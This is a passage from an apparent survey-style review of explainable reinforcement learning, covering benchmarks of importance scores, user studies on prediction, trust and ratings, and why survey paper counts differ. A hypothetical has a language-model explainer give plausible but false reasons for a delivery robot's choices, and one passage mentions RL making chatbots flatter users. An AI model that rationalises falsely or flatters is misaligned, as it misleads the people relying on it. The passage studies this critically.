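| DeepSHAP | 0.188 (2nd) | 0.663 (2nd) | 5.988 (2nd) | 4.321 (3rd) |
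| TabularLIME | 0.323 (5th) | 0.472 (5th) | 6.179 (1st) | 3.755 (1st) |

Xiong and colleagues invented TabularSHAP, which trains a group of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. They attribute its middling results in the noise tests to the weak theoretical basis of adding noise. They may be right, but masking has a similar weakness. For example, replacing the delivery robot's battery reading with zero gives the network the reading of a flat battery rather than marking the charge as unknown.

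A high stability score is also easy to get, because an explanation that listed the same inputs in every state would be perfectly stable but uninformative. All five measures evaluate the network's outputs or the explanations themselves, not the return, so a method that marked the road sign as important would score well even though the sign doesn't affect the agent's success.

The benchmark measures only the fidelity and stability of importance scores. It does not cover readable policies, surrogates offered as explanations in their own right, or summaries of behaviour, and it does not use human evaluation. Milani and colleagues had called for benchmarks that compare explanations of one type, such as decision trees, and others that compare any explanations for a given task, and they considered human evaluation necessary for both. Xiong and colleagues chose automatic measures because testers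 differ in skill, experiments take time and money, and people may prefer a persuasive explanation to an accurate one.

Their best evidence that an explanation can be useful comes from outside the benchmark. Computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* kept repeating a basic attack when they should have followed it with a special move. TabularSHAP pointed to the input that records whether the special move is available, which was set to "no". Engineers then found a bug that kept the game from registering that the fighter was still on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the combination. One success chosen by the method's inventors is weak evidence, but it does address whether an explanation helps anyone, which none of the five measures covers.

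## Experiments that test whether people understand an agent

Researchers have to show an explanation to people to find out whether it helps them. They can't observe understanding directly, so each experiment measures something participants do or say.

Experiments commonly measure how well people predict an agent's actions, their mental model of the agent (their picture of how it works), their satisfaction with its explanations, and their trust in it. At the delivery robot's depot, a researcher could test the first two by asking the dispatcher to predict the robot's next action and to describe how it decides. Researchers usually measure satisfaction and trust by asking her to rate from 1 to 5 how much she agrees with statements such as "The explanations were satisfying" or "The robot is reliable". They can check her predictions and descriptions against the robot, but her ratings record only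 her opinion.

### Scoring predictions

Qing and colleagues propose a "hit rate" for predictions. Their formula appears to be the mean squared difference between the action that a participant predicted and the action that the agent took, over N trials:

Σ |a_pred − a_RL|² / N

A hit rate is normally the share of correct answers, but with this formula a lower number is better, and someone who predicts every action correctly scores 0.

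The formula also treats actions as quantities. If "deliver" is 0 and "charge" is 1, a dispatcher who gets eight out of ten predictions right scores 0.2, which is her error rate. If the robot can also wait, and "wait" is 2, then when the robot delivers, predicting "wait" adds 4 to the sum and predicting "charge" adds 1, though both predictions are equally wrong. Squared differences make sense for quantities such as a steering angle, but the share of correct predictions is a better measure for a choice between named actions.

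The share of correct predictions means little without a comparison. If a robot delivers nine times out of ten, someone who always predicts "deliver" is right 90% of the time without seeing any explanation. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants predicted the moves of an agent playing *Pac-Man*. Saliency maps that marked whole objects helped them no more than plain screenshots did.

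### Causal explanations in *StarCraft II*

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of an agent that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. They first drew a graph showing which quantities in the game influence which others, and through which actions. A program estimated the size of each influence during the agent's training.

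The program explains an action by following the graph from that action to the rewards and reporting the start and end of the chain. To explain why the agent did not take a different action, it traces the chains for both actions and reports only the differences. For example, its explanation for why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks is that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

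The researchers recruited 120 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 30 to each of four groups. One group saw the causal explanations, and another saw a more detailed version. A third saw an older method's explanations, which name only the quantities that an action is likely to increase. The control group saw no explanations.

All participants watched five short clips of the game, and those given explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing.

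People scored an average of 10.9 out of 16 with the causal explanations, 10.2 with the detailed version, 9.0 with the older method and 8.5 in the control group. The 2.4-point difference between the causal explanations and the control group has a p-value of 0.006, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the explanations had no effect. (Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.) The size of the benefit is less certain, since the paper's interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points. People given the detailed version had more to read and did not score significantly higher than the control group.

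Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so Madumal and colleagues also scored the answers a second way, counting "I don't know" as wrong. The averages hardly changed. With this scoring, participants who received causal explanations got an average of about 5.5 of the eight clips right, compared with 4.2 in the control group.

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the average lead of the causal explanations, with p-values in brackets.

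| Rating | Lead over no explanation | Lead over the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (0.061) | 0.87 (0.012) |
| Sufficient detail | 0.75 (0.039) | 1.01 (0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (0.082) | 0.74 (0.029) |
| Understand | 0.33 (0.497) | 0.40 (0.316) |

People rated the causal explanations as clearly more satisfying than the older ones, but significantly better than no explanation only for sufficient detail. The comparison with no explanation is hard to interpret because the control group had no explanations to rate. The "understand" rating is the only one with no significant difference in either column, although it is the closest in meaning to what the prediction test was supposed to measure. People who saw causal explanations predicted the agent better, but they were not noticeably surer that they understood it.

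Trust did not differ significantly between groups either, on any of four ratings of whether the agent inspired confidence and was predictable, reliable and safe. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to promote trust. They suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it did play badly, an accurate explanation should not have raised trust in it. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which the causal explanations did better.

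### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well the same people could describe an agent and predict its actions. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chooses which quarter of a map to attack. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

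One group of participants saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Reward bars use reward decomposition to show how many points of each type the agent expects from each action. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw the choice and its explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers marked these descriptions against a list of concepts, such as the aim of maximising the score.

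Participants who received both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Judging from the published test statistic, the explanations account for about 12% of the variation in the two groups' scores. Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement over the control group.

At three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted the agent's action least accurately, and the control group predicted it most accurately. At one of these, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

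Explanations made little difference at the other decisions. At four of them, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without explanations. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. Anderson and colleagues analysed each decision separately because combining such different situations cancels out the effects. Their results suggest that too much information can make predictions worse, but three decisions picked out afterwards are weak evidence for this.

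In their descriptions, eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, also noted that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. The agent had learned these incorrect estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked allies at random. An engineer would want to know about this flaw, but a prediction test would probably miss it. The trained agent seemed to attack allies only when it had no other option, so knowing about the flaw would rarely help anyone predict its next move.

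### Preferences, ratings and performance

Preference is easier to measure than understanding. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) measured preference in a pilot survey of 82 people. Participants saw pairs of explanations about an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Some explanations covered the consequences of the agent's next action, and others covered the consequences of its whole policy. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that helped them more to understand the agent, then said which properties had influenced them. They preferred explanations that dealt with strategy and gave plenty of information.

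The survey did not test whether the preferred explanations improved understanding, and the researchers report percentages without significance tests. They also warn that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial. People's preference for ample information is not a reason to provide it, given how participants with the most information fared at some decisions in Anderson and colleagues' game.

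Van der Waa and colleagues designed their method to answer contrastive questions too. It simulates the agent's policy and the user's alternative, then reports how the consequences differ. Miller's review suggests that people want such answers, but *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* identifies conditions in which complete explanations were generally more effective. It points out that readers of a contrastive explanation must also refer back to the other policy.

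Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, directly compared ratings with performance. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* for different rewards. One agent ate dots, one ate energy pills and hunted ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 online participants answered 16 questions about which goal an agent was pursuing, with four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

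| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar training situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants rated their understanding almost equally high with the sentence and with the video, though their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. They rated their understanding lowest with the reward forecast, which came second in accuracy. Confidence in individual answers also predicted accuracy poorly. Answers that participants were "very confident" about were right only 20.8% of the time with the sentence, compared with 60.3% with the video.

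People could sometimes answer correctly without understanding much about the agent. The reward forecast worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, with 50.5% accuracy. Only that agent received negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. The saliency maps seem to have misled people, since the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagreed about which parts of the screen matter for each goal. Atrey and colleagues had found a similar gap between what saliency maps mark and what viewers conclude from them.

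Towers helped develop three of the four methods, including the two that did best. A question about long-term goals also favours methods that describe the future, and the experiment had no group without explanations. These are good reasons to doubt the ranking. They matter less for the finding about ratings, because a test that favoured the video would not explain why people felt they understood the sentence.

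Researchers still treat high ratings as evidence that explanations work. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants saw small diagrams of the causes at work in particular game states. They rated the diagrams 4.63 on average for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability, and the paper concludes that participants found the explanations highly effective. These ratings show that participants liked the diagrams, but testing whether the diagrams improved their understanding requires questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong.

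### Trust in plausible explanations

Pierson, in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, also found a gap between trust and performance. The experiment compared three forms of explanation for agents that play *Ms. Pac-Man*. One was a video summary made with an adapted version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects varied scenes in which the choice of action matters a great deal. According to Milani and colleagues, the original method measures the importance of a state as

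I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

When the delivery robot's battery is at 30%, the values of 9 and 1 give an importance of 8. With a full battery, the values are 10 and 9, so the importance is only 1. A summary would therefore favour the scene at 30%. Milani and colleagues note that such summaries tend to show extreme situations and do not help people see how the scenes fit together.

Pierson also built explanations from data about how the agents interacted with the game, and gave some participants both forms. The 232 participants predicted an agent's moves, identified the areas that mattered to it and the risks it faced, and judged its overall abilities. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, although the most helpful form depended on the context. Participants' reported trust in an assessment did not directly correlate with their performance, and Pierson recommends measuring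 trust and effectiveness separately. *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024), a journal article, appears to report the same experiment.

The gap matters most when an explanation is false. Milani and colleagues warn about plausible rationalisations from systems that learn from explanations written by people, as the language model behind Object D did. People can trust such explanations even when they are unrelated to the agent's decision.

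Suppose the robot's network reacts to the hour of day and sends it to charge every evening, while Object D's sentences always give a low battery as the reason. Batteries usually run low by evening, so both explanations lead to the same prediction on nine days out of ten. A dispatcher who believes the sentences will predict the robot correctly on those nine days, and each success will increase her trust in them. One morning the battery is nearly flat, so she expects the robot to charge, but it sets out and gets stranded.

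A prediction test that used only ordinary days would give the false sentences a score of 90%. To expose them, a researcher would have to include test cases with flat batteries in the morning and full ones in the evening, much as Atrey and colleagues changed the state of a game to test claims about saliency maps. Asking the dispatcher whether the sentences are useful would not expose them, because she believes they are. Milani and colleagues argue that user studies in general should test whether explanations are useful and accurate, as well as whether people believe they are useful.

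More trust is therefore not always a better result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. The researchers sensibly set separate hypotheses for participants' ability to find the causes of an agent's failures, their satisfaction, their trust and their mental effort. One was that explanations would increase trust in the agent, even though participants had to work out why it had done something unexpected or undesirable. A good explanation of a serious fault ought to make people trust the agent less.

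A better aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting an agent only as far as its abilities justify. To measure it, researchers need agents that differ in quality or purpose, so that a participant who trusts them all equally can't do well. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants studied how each agent behaved and then compared pairs of agents, which tested whether explanations helped them choose a suitable agent for a specific task. The study measured satisfaction separately.

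### Participants, games and sessions

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding grade of evidence requires experts to use an explanation in their real work. The five experiments by Madumal, Anderson, van der Waa, Towers, Pierson and their colleagues all used games or a simple grid instead. Anderson and colleagues chose people without training in AI to find out what lay users understand. Their results may not apply to the air traffic staff Vouros had in mind, who know their field well and have to decide quickly.

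The games were also simpler than most real tasks. In the version of *StarCraft II*, the agent had four actions and the graph covered nine quantities. Designers drawing such a graph for a city's deliveries might not know all the influences, and people might not be able to read the finished graph.

The sessions were short. Half of the participants in Towers and colleagues' study finished within about 14 minutes, and those in Madumal and colleagues' study took about 40 minutes. Even two hours is little time to develop trust in a system or to lose it after a failure. The dispatcher at the depot would see the robot fail many times in a year, and no experiment this short can show whether an explanation would still influence her after those failures.

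The results are harder to compare because the studies used different questions and scoring. Madumal and colleagues used published scales for satisfaction and trust, but Towers and colleagues wrote their own rating questions, and Anderson and colleagues devised their own marking scheme. Several people in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study by Towers and colleagues said that the task or the explanations had confused them, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear instructions. All five groups also tested at least one kind of explanation that they had helped to develop. The findings may still be right, but independent teams would need to repeat the experiments before anyone could rely on the size of the effects.

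### Definitions that combine several outcomes

Some definitions of the disputed words combine several of these outcomes. Puiutta and Veith's "interpretability" joins understanding with prediction, and Qing and colleagues' "explainability" adds explanations suited to the user. These definitions work well if the outcomes rise and fall together, but in the experiments the outcomes often did not.

The causal explanations in *StarCraft II* may not qualify under a definition that requires good results on every measure, because participants predicted better but did not report significantly better understanding. A definition that requires good results on only one measure could include the sentence about Ms. Pac-Man's next action because of its ratings, but it would also let authors choose whichever measure suited their method and still call it explainable.

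Authors can also leave out outcomes when they repeat a definition. Puiutta and Veith defined "interpretability", and their definition ended with prediction. Towers and colleagues credit them with a definition of "explainability" that omits prediction and requires only that an explanation correctly describe how the model works inside and that users be able to follow it.

A definition based only on prediction would be clearer, but it would have to specify what people should predict. Madumal and colleagues asked about the agent's next action. Towers and colleagues asked about its goal, because RL agents learn to maximise their reward over a whole episode, not at the next step. This choice can change whether an explanation counts as successful. The sentence in the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment states the agent's next action, so anyone who reads it could pass a test on that action, but participants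 who read it identified the agent's goal only 28.7% of the time.

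## How many papers the surveys find

Counts of XRL research range from thirteen methods in a 2020 survey to more than 250 papers in a 2026 survey. The surveys used different search methods, covered different years and had different rules for what belongs in the field. These choices affected the counts at least as much as the survey's date did, so the increase is not a reliable measure of the field's growth.

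### From thirteen methods to more than 250 papers

Puiutta and Veith searched Google Scholar for work from 2010 to 2020, using phrases such as "explainable reinforcement learning" and "XRL". They then replaced "explainable" with similar words and searched the reference lists of the papers they found. The replacements included "transparent", "understandable" and "explainable" itself, but not "interpretable". This may be a slip, since they wanted the whole field to adopt the term "interpretability".

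They called their list non-exhaustive. Their discussion mentions 13 selected methods, but their table has 18 entries. Three methods (expected consequences, soft decision trees and linear model U-trees) appear twice because they give both global and local explanations, so the table contains 15 different methods. Bekkemoen also reports 15 for this survey.

Milani and colleagues found 92 papers that met their criteria but reviewed only 49, which they describe as a representative sample. The number reviewed therefore understates the size of the field. To qualify, a paper had to be published, deal with a single agent and name explainability or interpretability as a goal. The team excluded papers that explained only the agent's environment.

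Wells and Bednarz (2021) found 25 papers for *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*. They searched four digital libraries for full papers published since 2014, combining "reinforcement learning" with ten other terms, such as "explainable", "black box" and "human in the loop". The search produced 520 results, or 404 without duplicates. After reading titles and abstracts they kept 69, and after reading those papers in full they kept 20. They then examined 15 papers that the 20 had cited and added five of them.

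Bekkemoen says the same review covers 33 studies. The review's main table has 32 entries because it repeats papers with more than one purpose, which may explain most of the difference.

For the 2023 review, Bekkemoen searched titles and abstracts in five databases. A paper had to contain either "XRL" or both "reinforcement learning" and at least one of eleven terms, including "explainable", "interpretable", "transparent" and "black box". It also had to be peer-reviewed, in English, not focused on multiple agents, and driven by explainability. This produced 136 studies. Another 53, more than a quarter of the final 189, came from checking the papers those studies cited and the papers that cited them.

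Saulières began with the papers in 12 earlier surveys, added XRL papers that those papers cited, and then searched Google Scholar. A paper from the Google Scholar search qualified if it proposed or used an XRL method, regardless of how often it had been cited. The survey covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and places 238 of them directly within XRL.

The table also lists other surveys whose papers Bekkemoen counted, including those by Alharin and colleagues (2020) and Hickling and colleagues (2022). A dash means neither the survey's statement of its scope nor Bekkemoen's summary gives the detail.

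| Survey | Appeared | Search | Years covered | What it includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puiutta and Veith | 2020 | Google Scholar, then reference lists | 2010–2020 | Selected methods | 15 (13 in the text) |
| Alharin and colleagues | 2020 | — | — | — | 53 (Bekkemoen's count) |
| Heuillet and colleagues | 2020 | — | — | Mainly studies that link explainability directly to RL | 19 (Bekkemoen's count) |
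| Wells and Bednarz | 2021 | Four digital libraries, then citations | Since 2014 | Full papers with a way to explain an agent's actions or policy | 25 |
| Glanois and colleagues | 2021 | — | Mainly the previous ten years | Interpretable RL | 119 (Bekkemoen's count) |
| Milani and colleagues | 2022 | — | — | Published work on single agents with explainability or interpretability as a stated goal | 49, from 92 candidates |
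| Krajna and colleagues | 2022 | — | — | XRL, including multi-agent work | 28 (Bekkemoen's count) |
| Hickling and colleagues | 2022 | — | — | XRL methods, grouped by application | 56 (Bekkemoen's count) |
| Vouros | 2023 | — | — | Deep RL | No count readily available |
| Bekkemoen | 2023 | Five databases, then citations | 2017 to mid-2022 | Peer-reviewed work in English, driven by explainability and not focused on multiple agents | 189 |
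| Saulières | 2026 | 12 earlier surveys, citations and Google Scholar | Up to 2024 | Papers that propose or use an XRL method | Over 250, with 238 directly in XRL |

### Why the counts do not form a growth curve

The number of papers in a survey doesn't measure the size of the field, since surveys from the same year differ widely. The three from 2020 cover 15, 19 and 53 papers, and the three from 2022 cover 28, 49 and 56. The review by Wells and Bednarz covers fewer than half as many papers as the one by Alharin and colleagues from a year earlier.

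Some authors did not intend to count every paper. Puiutta and Veith wanted examples for each of their categories, and Milani and colleagues deliberately took a sample. The size of a sample depends mostly on how many papers its authors have room to discuss.

Even the surveys that aim to be complete cover overlapping periods, so later totals include papers that earlier surveys already counted. If researchers published exactly 30 XRL papers a year, a complete survey would include 60 papers after two years and 240 after eight, even though the yearly output hadn't increased.

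Later authors also build on earlier surveys. Bekkemoen used previous reviews to choose search terms, and Saulières took most of the starting material from such reviews. A survey that pools 12 others will almost certainly include more papers than any one of them, even if the field hasn't grown since.

Because researchers disagree about the vocabulary, a survey's choice of search words affects which papers it finds. Wells and Bednarz combined "reinforcement learning" with ten other terms. Three of these concern visualisation or visual analytics, but none is "interpretable", "interpretability" or "transparent". Their search could therefore miss a paper on an "interpretable policy" but would find one on a visual display of the same policy. They name visualisation as one of the trends in the field, and their search terms may have made it look more common than it was.

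Bekkemoen used a wider range of search terms, but they don't include "interpretability" either. They do include "interpret", which may also find "interpretability", depending on how a database handles word endings. After two rounds of searching, Bekkemoen noticed that "XRL" was missing too. A further search in July 2023 included it and raised the total from 183 to 189.

Inclusion rules make a similar difference. Bekkemoen left out work in which explainability was a by-product, whereas Saulières includes eight papers that studied hierarchical policies for other reasons. One is a 2001 paper about an agent that learns to play the computer game *Digger*. Bekkemoen covered only papers from 2017 onwards, partly because few XRL studies existed before then. Saulières also lists a master's thesis and a study of several cooperating agents, which Bekkemoen's rules on peer review and multi-agent work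 would probably have excluded.

Saulières's survey is the larger of the two, but it leaves out some studies that Bekkemoen's includes. Bekkemoen's review isn't among the 12 surveys that Saulières started from, so comparing their lists gives a rough check on both. Bekkemoen lists 18 studies of agents that are readable by design, and only about half of them appear among the 54 works that Saulières places in the corresponding group. Some of the others may be elsewhere in Saulières's survey, but at least two are missing from its references, a 2021 paper by Gorji and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Cao and colleagues, even though both fall within the years it covers.

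If two people search independently under the same rules, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many papers both missed. A search that finds half of the papers on the other person's list has probably found about half of all the papers that exist. These two lists follow different rules and draw on some of the same earlier surveys, so their overlap can't give a reliable total. It still suggests that more than 238 papers meet at least one survey's criteria.

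### Better evidence of growth

Counts by year within a single survey are more useful, because the search words and inclusion rules stay the same. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, four came from 2017, six from 2018 and 15 from 2019. Their search also covered 2014 to 2016, but they found no papers from those years.

Bekkemoen ran the whole selection process twice with nearly the same method, finding 121 studies on 13 October 2021 and 183 on 24 July 2022. The first total averages about two studies a month since the start of 2017, and the 62 added later average six or seven a month.

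This comparison probably exaggerates the increase. An average over almost five years hides the growth that had already happened by 2021, and the second search may have picked up older papers that the first had missed. Databases also take time to list new papers. Still, both reviews show an increase, and neither depends on comparing one author's rules with another's.

In 2020, Heuillet and colleagues wrote that a subject including RL "has not been extensively studied". Two years later, Qing and colleagues referred to "a large volume of literature". The two remarks are about different things, so rapid growth may not be the reason they differ.

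Heuillet and colleagues were discussing how well XAI techniques help people understand models that do something other than classification, and they gave RL as an example. Qing and colleagues meant all work that sheds light on how RL agents operate, including work on agents that are readable from the start, which might not need any general XAI technique. There could therefore have been plenty of research on how RL agents operate but little on how well XAI techniques explain them. Neither remark includes a number.

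The counts also leave out the most recent papers. Saulières's survey appeared in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024. The ten method papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier show that researchers are still publishing on the subject, but they don't show whether the yearly output has risen or fallen.

### The missing denominator

The number of XRL papers can rise without explainability receiving a larger share of attention within RL. For example, if XRL papers rose from 4 to 15 a year while all RL papers rose from 1,000 to 3,750, the share would be 0.4% in both years. Calculating the real share would require yearly totals for RL, and comparing XRL with the rest of XAI would require yearly totals for XAI. The table's counts come with neither. Puiutta and Veith contrasted the abundant work on XAI with the smaller amount on XRL but gave no figures.

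Counting each year's database results for "explainable" and "reinforcement learning" would be a misleading way to fill the gap. Only 20 of the 404 unique results that Wells and Bednarz found were relevant. Checking titles and abstracts was not reliable either, since 49 of the 69 papers that passed that check failed the second.

Many of the rejected papers mentioned RL only in a general description of AI. Others presented explanation tools for machine learning as a whole but applied them only to classification. A third group used RL to explain other kinds of models. Saulières describes several such works, including some in which an RL agent searches for changes to an input that would make a classifier give a different answer. These papers match the same search words even though they do not explain RL itself.

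The share of irrelevant results could also change over time. If more authors mention both RL and explainability in their introductions, the number of results will rise even without more research on XRL. A sound comparison would apply one search and one set of rules to every year and check a random sample of the results by hand. Bekkemoen published enough detail for another researcher to extend the search to 2026, which would at least show how the number of qualifying papers has changed.

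### Research that the label leaves out

Researchers were working on ways to explain agents' decisions long before the term "XRL" was in use. Wells and Bednarz describe a 1994 system by Johnson that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. The system went back to the moment of a decision, changed the situation in many small ways and recorded which changes led to a different action. The pilot hadn't learned by RL, so the system isn't XRL, but the same procedure would work on the delivery robot's network.

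Some neighbouring research does use RL, including hierarchical RL, which produces the hierarchical policies mentioned above, and relational RL, in which an agent reasons about objects and the relations between them instead of raw data. A relational delivery robot could base a decision on the parcel being on board and the charger being near the customer. A person could read those relations as an explanation, even if the designers only wanted an agent that coped better with new towns. Saulières covers both areas briefly but doesn't attempt a full count of the papers in either.

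Explainable planning is a separate field with its own surveys. A planning program takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its conditions and effects, and works out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It doesn't have to learn by trial and error, but people ask many of the same questions about it as about an RL agent, such as why it chose one action over another or why it can't do what they want.

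Saulières describes a method by Sreedharan and colleagues for cases in which the user's picture of the world differs from the program's. Suppose a dispatcher doesn't know that a bridge is closed, so she thinks the delivery robot has taken a needlessly long route. The method looks for the smallest set of corrections to her picture that would make the robot's plan the best one there too. Here it would tell her only that the bridge is closed. XRL researchers could use this idea, but they might not find it by searching for "reinforcement learning".

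Saulières also recommends statistical model checking, in which software runs a system many times to estimate how confident people can be that it has a stated property. Engineers could use it to test whether the robot ever sets out with less than 20% charge. They would learn something important about the policy, but not why it made any single decision, so it is debatable whether such work belongs in a count of XRL papers.

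Bekkemoen leaves out two other areas with similar aims. Safe RL tries to keep agents within safety limits during training and use. In human-in-the-loop RL, a person gives the agent feedback as it learns, which can make its behaviour easier for people to predict. The only exceptions are six human-in-the-loop studies, which Bekkemoen includes because they use the feedback specifically for explainability. Reviews of explainable robots and other goal-driven systems also overlap with XRL. Wells and Bednarz mention one by Anjomshoae and colleagues that covers 62 papers, some on RL.

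Surveys may include some mechanistic interpretability papers on networks trained by RL and miss others on the same question. Researchers in this area try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. Some study networks that learned to play chess by RL, for example to find out whether a network represents a threat to the king. This work fits most definitions of XRL, but the researchers may describe their subject as "neural networks" or name the program, such as AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Bekkemoen's search would find such a paper only if its title or abstract also contained "reinforcement learning" or "XRL".

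Language models make the boundary even harder to draw. Companies now routinely use RL to train the models behind chatbots, so a study of why such a model gives a certain answer could count as research on an RL agent, though researchers would be more likely to call it research on language models. Bekkemoen's search covers papers only up to mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Saulières's chapter on related fields includes neither language models nor mechanistic interpretability.

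Counting every such study as XRL would instead make the total too high. A language model acquires much of its ability by learning to predict text, and RL usually comes later. If researchers find the part of a network that stores the capitals of countries, they have probably explained something the model learned from text. A study of why RL made the model more likely to flatter its users is much more clearly XRL. To separate the two, a survey author would have to find out which stage of training produced the behaviour, and can't do that by searching titles and abstracts.

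## Which studies are scarce, and the reasons given

User studies and comparisons between methods are both scarce in XRL research. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within XRL, only 55 (about 23%) evaluate their method with a user study, and the same number compare its explanations with those of another XRL method.

### User studies and comparisons

The two separate counts are oddly identical, and the survey presents them in nearly the same words, so one of the figures may be a copying error. An earlier preprint can't settle this, because Saulières only called the proportion of works with user studies "relatively small" there and gave no number for either kind of test. The survey also doesn't define what qualifies as a user study or a comparison, so repeating the count might give a different result.

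Milani and colleagues had also noticed the shortage of user studies, as had Wells and Bednarz, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the figures for user studies and comparisons are both right, between 128 and 183 of the 238 papers contain neither. The number is 128 if no paper contains both, and 183 if the same 55 papers contain both.

Some of the user studies may also reveal little about understanding. Towers and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only a few papers, though a growing number, include objective questions for participants. An experiment on XAI in general shows the risk of relying on opinions. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly improved their scores, although some differences, including one in a comparison with people who got no explanation, were not significant. Participants' answers to the final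 survey questions did not differ significantly between groups. Researchers who had used only those questions might have concluded that the useful explanations were no better than placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but give no information.

Puiutta and Veith selected thirteen methods for their 2020 survey and counted only five that researchers had evaluated with non-expert users for satisfaction or usefulness. Only three of those five offered contrastive explanations: the causal explanations by Madumal and colleagues, the expected consequences by van der Waa and colleagues, and a method by Sequeira and Gervasio that summarises an agent's behaviour.

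Puiutta and Veith's 38% (five of thirteen methods) and Saulières's later 23% don't establish that the share with user studies fell. Puiutta and Veith chose examples for their categories, and one more or one fewer user study among the thirteen would change their share by about 8 percentage points. Their share is 33% if the total is the 15 different methods in their table. They also counted only tests with non-experts, whereas Saulières counted user studies in general and regards experts and developers as possible users. Saulières's survey includes work by all five teams that Puiutta and Veith credited, so the two figures partly cover the same research. The later figure also combines all years up to 2024, so it can't show whether user studies have become more or less common.

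### Policies, actions and sequences

Saulières also counts works by what they explain. Most explain a policy, and very few explain a particular sequence of interactions between an agent and its environment.

| What the works explain | Approaches | Works |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Readable policies (88), readable descriptions of the environment or task (49), summaries (29), visual analysis (10) | 176 |
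| A single action | Importance of inputs (54), expected outcomes (31), both (4) | 90 |
| A sequence | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6), important elements (4), readable descriptions of the environment or task (3) | 13 |

The parts of the middle row add up to 89, so there is a small error somewhere. More importantly, the three totals add up to 279, although only 238 papers fall directly within XRL. Saulières gives no counting rule in the survey but seems to count a work once in every group that includes it. For example, the 2023 paper on Shapley values by Beechey and colleagues appears under both policies and actions. A 2023 paper by Sequeira and Gervasio appears twice among the policy summaries and once under actions.

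The totals also include works that had other aims. Thirty of these are works on policies: eight on hierarchical policies, four on decision trees, 11 on readable rewards or environments and seven on relational RL. The three totals are therefore not shares of the 238 papers. Leaving out those 30 works would barely affect the comparison, because explanations of sequences would still make up only about 5% of the entries.

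An explanation of a sequence of actions can answer questions that an explanation of one action can't. Suppose the delivery robot makes two deliveries without charging and gets stranded on the third. By then the battery is too low to reach the customer or the charger, so an explanation of its last decision would do little to help the dispatcher. She needs to know which earlier decision left the robot stranded.

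Saulières describes two ways to answer the dispatcher. Guo, Wu and colleagues train a model that predicts an episode's final reward and marks the moments that mattered most for it, such as the moves that led to a defeat in *Pong*. Alabdulkarim and Riedl let the user propose a different action. Their method then follows the agent's usual policy and compares each type of reward with that of the original sequence. It might show the dispatcher that charging after the first delivery would have delayed the second parcel but avoided the breakdown.

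The size of this gap depends partly on how Saulières classifies the works. Another 13 works show people recordings of an agent's behaviour, but Saulières counts them as policy summaries because they aim to give an overview of the agent. Five more show what might follow a particular action, and these count as explanations of actions. Researchers therefore use sequences fairly often to explain an agent's policy or a single action, but they rarely explain why a particular sequence turned out as it did.

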